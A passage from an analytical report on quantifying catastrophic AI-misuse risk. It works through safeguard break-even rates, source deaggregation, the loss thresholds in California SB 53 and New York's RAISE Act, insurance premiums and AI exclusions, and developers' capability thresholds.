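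Jackson and colleagues mention Bayesian model averaging, which combines models by giving more weight to those that have predicted better. It works well in weather forecasting, where forecasters can update the weights every day. But the misuse record contains almost no catastrophes from which to learn weights for the rare end of the curve. Weights learned from common extortion losses might favour a model that is worse at predicting the largest ones.

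The teams can also test whether their results are stable. A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, measure how much each input contributes to the answer. If the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. In the three-source model, such an analysis would correctly identify a high rate for source C as the main concern, but it could not show whether that rate was 0.001 or 0.1.

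A more practical check is to list the assumptions behind each input, with the evidence for them and the team's confidence in them. For example, the assumption that only trained biologists can complete a step would fail if a trial showed that novices could do it with AI. The workshop's participants generally thought teams should update their risk models after such a result, a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI model, not only on fixed dates.

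A team that revises its model every few months will never accumulate a long record for any one version. It can still publish and keep the old versions, along with their predictions of moderate losses and of the results of planned trials. After several years, outsiders could check whether the revisions had improved those predictions, even if no catastrophe had occurred to test the rest of the curve.

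## Decisions that can be made without a full exceedance curve

A team may have to advise a government on whether to pay for a safeguard even if it can't show that its estimate of the incident rate is right. The estimate is still usable for that decision if every rate consistent with the evidence leads to the same choice.

### The rate at which a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose an attack from source C (biological attack) would cost 10 billion dollars, and a safeguard would halve the rate of such attacks. If the rate is c per year, the safeguard saves 5 billion dollars times c each year on average. It pays for itself when this saving exceeds its cost. In general, the break-even rate is

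c* = K / (rL)

where K is the yearly cost of the safeguard, r is the fraction of attacks it prevents and L is the loss per attack.

| Yearly cost | Break-even rate, per year | If the rate is between 0.0001 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0.00008 | Pays at every rate |
| $20 million | 0.004 | Depends on the rate |
| $600 million | 0.12 | Never pays |

The range spans a factor of a thousand, but it settles the first and third decisions. To settle the second, we only need to learn whether the rate is above 0.004.

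Different decisions depend on different ends of the range. To justify paying for a safeguard, an analyst needs a lower bound on the rate. A record with no attacks can't provide one, so the 0.0001 has to come from comparisons with other attacks or from experts. Someone who thinks such attacks happen less often than once in 12,500 years would turn down even the $400,000 safeguard. A regulator deciding whether to permit the release of an AI model needs an upper bound instead. The rule of three provides one, but after three years without an attack that bound is still one attack a year.

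The loss and the safeguard's effect are uncertain too. If the $400,000 safeguard prevented only 5% of attacks, its break-even rate would rise to 0.0008, which is inside the range. The analyst therefore has to check the choice against every plausible combination of rate, loss and effect.

When the break-even rate falls inside the range, as it does for the $20 million safeguard, the government has to weight the possible rates. With equal weights on rates of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the safeguard saves an average of $139 million a year and is clearly worth buying. Knowing the true rate would change the decision only at the two lowest rates, and avoiding the purchase in those cases is worth about $9 million a year on average. A government with these beliefs should therefore buy the safeguard without first spending much to refine its estimate of the rate. But this result depends on the highest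 rate. If the government thought the rate was either 0.1 or close to zero, the purchase would be justified only if it gave 0.1 a weight of at least 4%.

Another approach compares the worst mistakes without using weights. Buying the safeguard when the rate is 0.0001 wastes 19.5 million dollars a year. Not buying it when the rate is 0.1 costs 480 million a year more than buying it. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would therefore buy. If the top of the range were 0.005, the worst mistake from not buying would fall to 5 million a year, and the same government would decline. The decision therefore depends on where the range ends, which is hardly easier to agree on than the weights.

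Some comparisons do not require a rate. If two safeguards against source C cost the same, and one prevents half of the attacks while the other prevents a fifth, the first is better whatever the rate. When the safeguards protect against different sources, the comparison depends on the rates. Source A (criminal extortion) causes losses of at least a billion dollars at a rate of 0.02 a year, and with a tail exponent of 1.5 these losses average 3 billion dollars each. Halving their rate would save 30 million dollars a year. For the same money, halving source C's annual rate, c, would save more only if c is above 0.006.

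### Which source contributes most

The hazard integral adds all the sources together, so the total does not show which source is most likely to cause an exceedance. Seismologists recover this information by deaggregation, which divides each source's exceedance rate by the total:

share of source i = λᵢ(H > h) / λ(H > h)

The result is the probability that an event above the threshold came from source i.

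The same division can be made by event size. In one of Baker's examples, every earthquake occurs 10 km from the site and has a magnitude between 5 and 8. Earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more cause about 10% of the shaking above 0.2 g but 78% of the shaking above 1 g. An engineer worried about strong shaking should therefore study large earthquakes, even though small ones are far more common. Baker recommends that every hazard study publish this breakdown, and the U.S. Geological Survey does so for its own results.

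For a billion-dollar loss in the three-source model, the shares depend on source C's rate:

| Rate of source C, per year | Share of A (extortion) | Share of B (sabotage) | Share of C (biological attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 71% | 28% | 0.4% |
| 0.001 | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 6% | 78% |

All three shares change with c, so none of them is reliable. But source A causes 2.5 times as many exceedances as source B in every row, so a government can compare defences against extortion and sabotage without first estimating the rate of biological attacks. Source C causes the most exceedances only if its rate is above 0.02.

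Because the rates add, halving source A's rate removes 0.01 exceedances a year whatever source C's rate, c, is. The five-year probability falls by 4.5 percentage points (from 13.1% to 8.7%) if c is 0.0001, but by only 2.7 points if c is 0.1, because a disaster from source C is then fairly likely anyway.

An analyst should calculate the shares at the threshold that matters for the decision, because only source C contributes at thresholds that extortion and sabotage cannot reach.

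### Legal thresholds without probabilities

Lawmakers have already chosen thresholds of harm. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars of property damage. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and adds that a fall in share prices does not count as damage. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

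Both laws specify a harm threshold, but neither gives a time window or defines how probable a risk must be to count as material. Suppose a court decided that a 1% chance within five years was enough, or about 0.002 a year. If source C's rate could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1 a year, lawyers for either side could cite the estimate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier version of the New York bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That standard would have been stricter, but it also lacked a number.

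The laws also cover much less than the three-source model. A cyber attack or extortion counts only if the AI model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so a gang that closely directs its AI tools falls outside the definition. A biological attack counts if the AI model gives expert-level help, unless similar information was publicly available elsewhere. Most of sources A and B is therefore excluded, so the three-source model's 13% is not the probability of a catastrophe under either law. The excluded kinds of misuse are also the ones whose probability is easiest to estimate.

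Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, along with summaries of their risk assessments. Neither law requires those assessments to include a probability. This is defensible because there is so little evidence about biological attacks that a compulsory number could look more precise than it was. The state agencies will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. These may eventually help analysts estimate some rates. However, the definition of such an incident mostly requires that harm has occurred, so a biological attack that police stopped in time would not normally count.

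The European Union comes closer to asking for a probability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the "probability and severity of harm" for each major risk. They may give percentages and sums in euros, but may also write "unlikely" or rate the whole risk "moderate". The code does not specify what period the estimate should cover.

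The code of practice asks developers to forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk, and they may give the forecast as a probability distribution over dates. Developers must define these levels mainly by what a model can do, so the forecast is about capability rather than harm. A taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed combining these forecasts into an industry-wide one, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast could help an analyst estimate when an incident rate might start to change, but not by how much.

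### What an insurer needs to know

Insurers have to price risks, so a word such as "unlikely" is not enough. For natural disasters, they get the numbers from catastrophe models. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (Gao, 2026) describes how these models expand a few hundred historical events into tens of thousands of simulated ones. The models then calculate the physical damage from each event and convert it into financial losses. Ranking the losses by size gives an exceedance curve, which insurers use to set prices, buy their own insurance from other companies and decide how much risk to hold in one place.

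A large catastrophe model often takes more than two years to build and costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Gao. If a model of AI misuse took that long to build, the attackers it described would no longer exist by the time it was finished.

A common way to set a premium is to add a charge for extreme losses to the expected claim. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use this form for insurance against mistakes by AI agents:

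premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + k × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is a markup on the expected claim and k sets the charge for extreme losses. Suppose a policy pays $100 million if a company suffers a particular kind of attack, and the insurer sets θ at 0.2 and k at 0.05.

| Yearly chance of a claim | Expected claim | Average in the worst 5% of years | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
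| 0.01% | $10,000 | $200,000 | $22,000 |
| 1% | $1 million | $20 million | $2.2 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $100 million | $17 million |

If the evidence allows any of these probabilities, the insurer has no sound basis for a price. A cautious insurer would ask for 17 million dollars, and a customer who thought the risk was remote would refuse to pay it.

Suppose an insurer covered every extortion loss from source A and wanted to hold enough capital to pay any single loss up to the size exceeded once in 200 years. With 20 events a year above $1 million, it would need $590 million if the tail exponent is 1.3, $4 billion if it is 1.0 and $140 billion if it is 0.7. In practice, the insurer would cap what each policy pays. With a cap of $5 million, it pays the same whether a customer loses $50 million or $5 billion, so it can price the policy from moderate losses, which are common enough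 to count.

A cap on each policy does not help much if one event affects many customers. Xu and colleagues show that selling more policies does not remove this risk. Suppose the average claim per customer is $10,000 in an ordinary year and $1 million in a year when a shared system fails, which has a 1% chance of happening. The expected claim is then about $20,000 per customer, but its standard deviation stays near $98,000 however many customers the insurer has. Xu and colleagues propose handling such losses with limits, exclusions, insurance bought from other insurers or government support. Their paper is about AI agents that make mistakes at work, not criminals, but the calculation is the same if the shared cause is a leaked model or a flaw in popular software. They also note that AI agents have no history of settled claims yet.

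Many American insurers have responded by excluding AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that their interest in exclusions was already growing in July 2026. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. No state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

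Other policies don't mention AI, which a think tank warned could lead to disputed claims, including under cyber insurance (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects legal fights over the new wording.

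An insurer can decide to exclude a risk without estimating its rate, so the exclusions are not evidence that insurers consider AI misuse likely. They may only show that insurers can't price AI risk or fear many claims at once. The exclusions in general liability policies also seem aimed mainly at customers' own use of AI. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, warns of gaps in cover for businesses that use generative AI anywhere in their work. A company attacked by criminals using AI would more often claim on its cyber policy, where the missing wording may matter more.

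### Capability thresholds, scenarios and ranges

AI developers mostly base their decisions on what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey that found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber attacks, for example, covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which sounds closer to a risk estimate but gives no figure. Anthropic removed cyber attacks as a separate category from its policy in February 2026. None of these policies' cyber thresholds includes a probability or a time period. Developers can state one in their risk reports on individual models, but the two state laws and the European code don't require them to give a number.

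Capability thresholds are one of several alternatives to an exceedance curve, and each leaves something out:

| Approach | Decision it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | When a developer should add safeguards | How often people attack and how much damage they do |
| Scenario test | Whether an organization could cope with a given event | How likely the event is, and events nobody thought to test |
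| Range of probabilities | Spending for which the whole range gives one answer | Decisions whose break-even rate falls inside the range |

A capability threshold is useful because a developer can test for it before releasing a model, without waiting for an attack. But the threshold stays the same whether ten people or ten thousand want to misuse the model. It can also be hard to define precisely. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model's success rate on a complete simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. However, with the kind of interval they chose, one lucky success in any number of attempts is enough to meet this condition.

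Scenario tests work best for organizations that want to know whether they would survive a particular event. Suppose an insurer has 2,000 customers who use the same software, each with a policy that pays up to 5 million dollars. One flaw in that software could cost the insurer 10 billion dollars. If it has only 4 billion to pay claims, it can protect itself by insuring no more than 800 of those customers. It doesn't need to know how often such flaws occur, or ask underwriters to guess. But it gives up the income from 1,200 customers, and without a rate it can't tell whether the protection is worth the lost income. It might also prepare for this flaw and overlook a cloud provider that all its customers share.

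A range of probabilities keeps more of the information an analyst has, and publishing the break-even rate with it lets readers see whether the uncertainty affects the decision. In Anterola and colleagues' model of cyber attacks, for example, public access to an AI model like Claude Mythos Preview adds 13.6 to 135.8 billion dollars of expected harm a year, depending on the baseline. If the developer's limit were 1 billion dollars a year, public access would exceed it across that whole range. The answer would change only if the model's other assumptions together overstated the harm by a factor of more than 13, which is possible.

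The answer is less clear if the developer admits only customers it has vetted. In the central case, vetting would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access. That threshold rises to 7.4% with the lowest baseline and falls to 0.74% with the highest, so a developer whose vetting cut harm to 3% could be on either side of the limit. Anterola and colleagues suggest measuring how often vetting accepts people it should reject, how often criminals take over approved accounts and how often users get around monitoring. A developer can start collecting these figures without knowing how many attackers there are.
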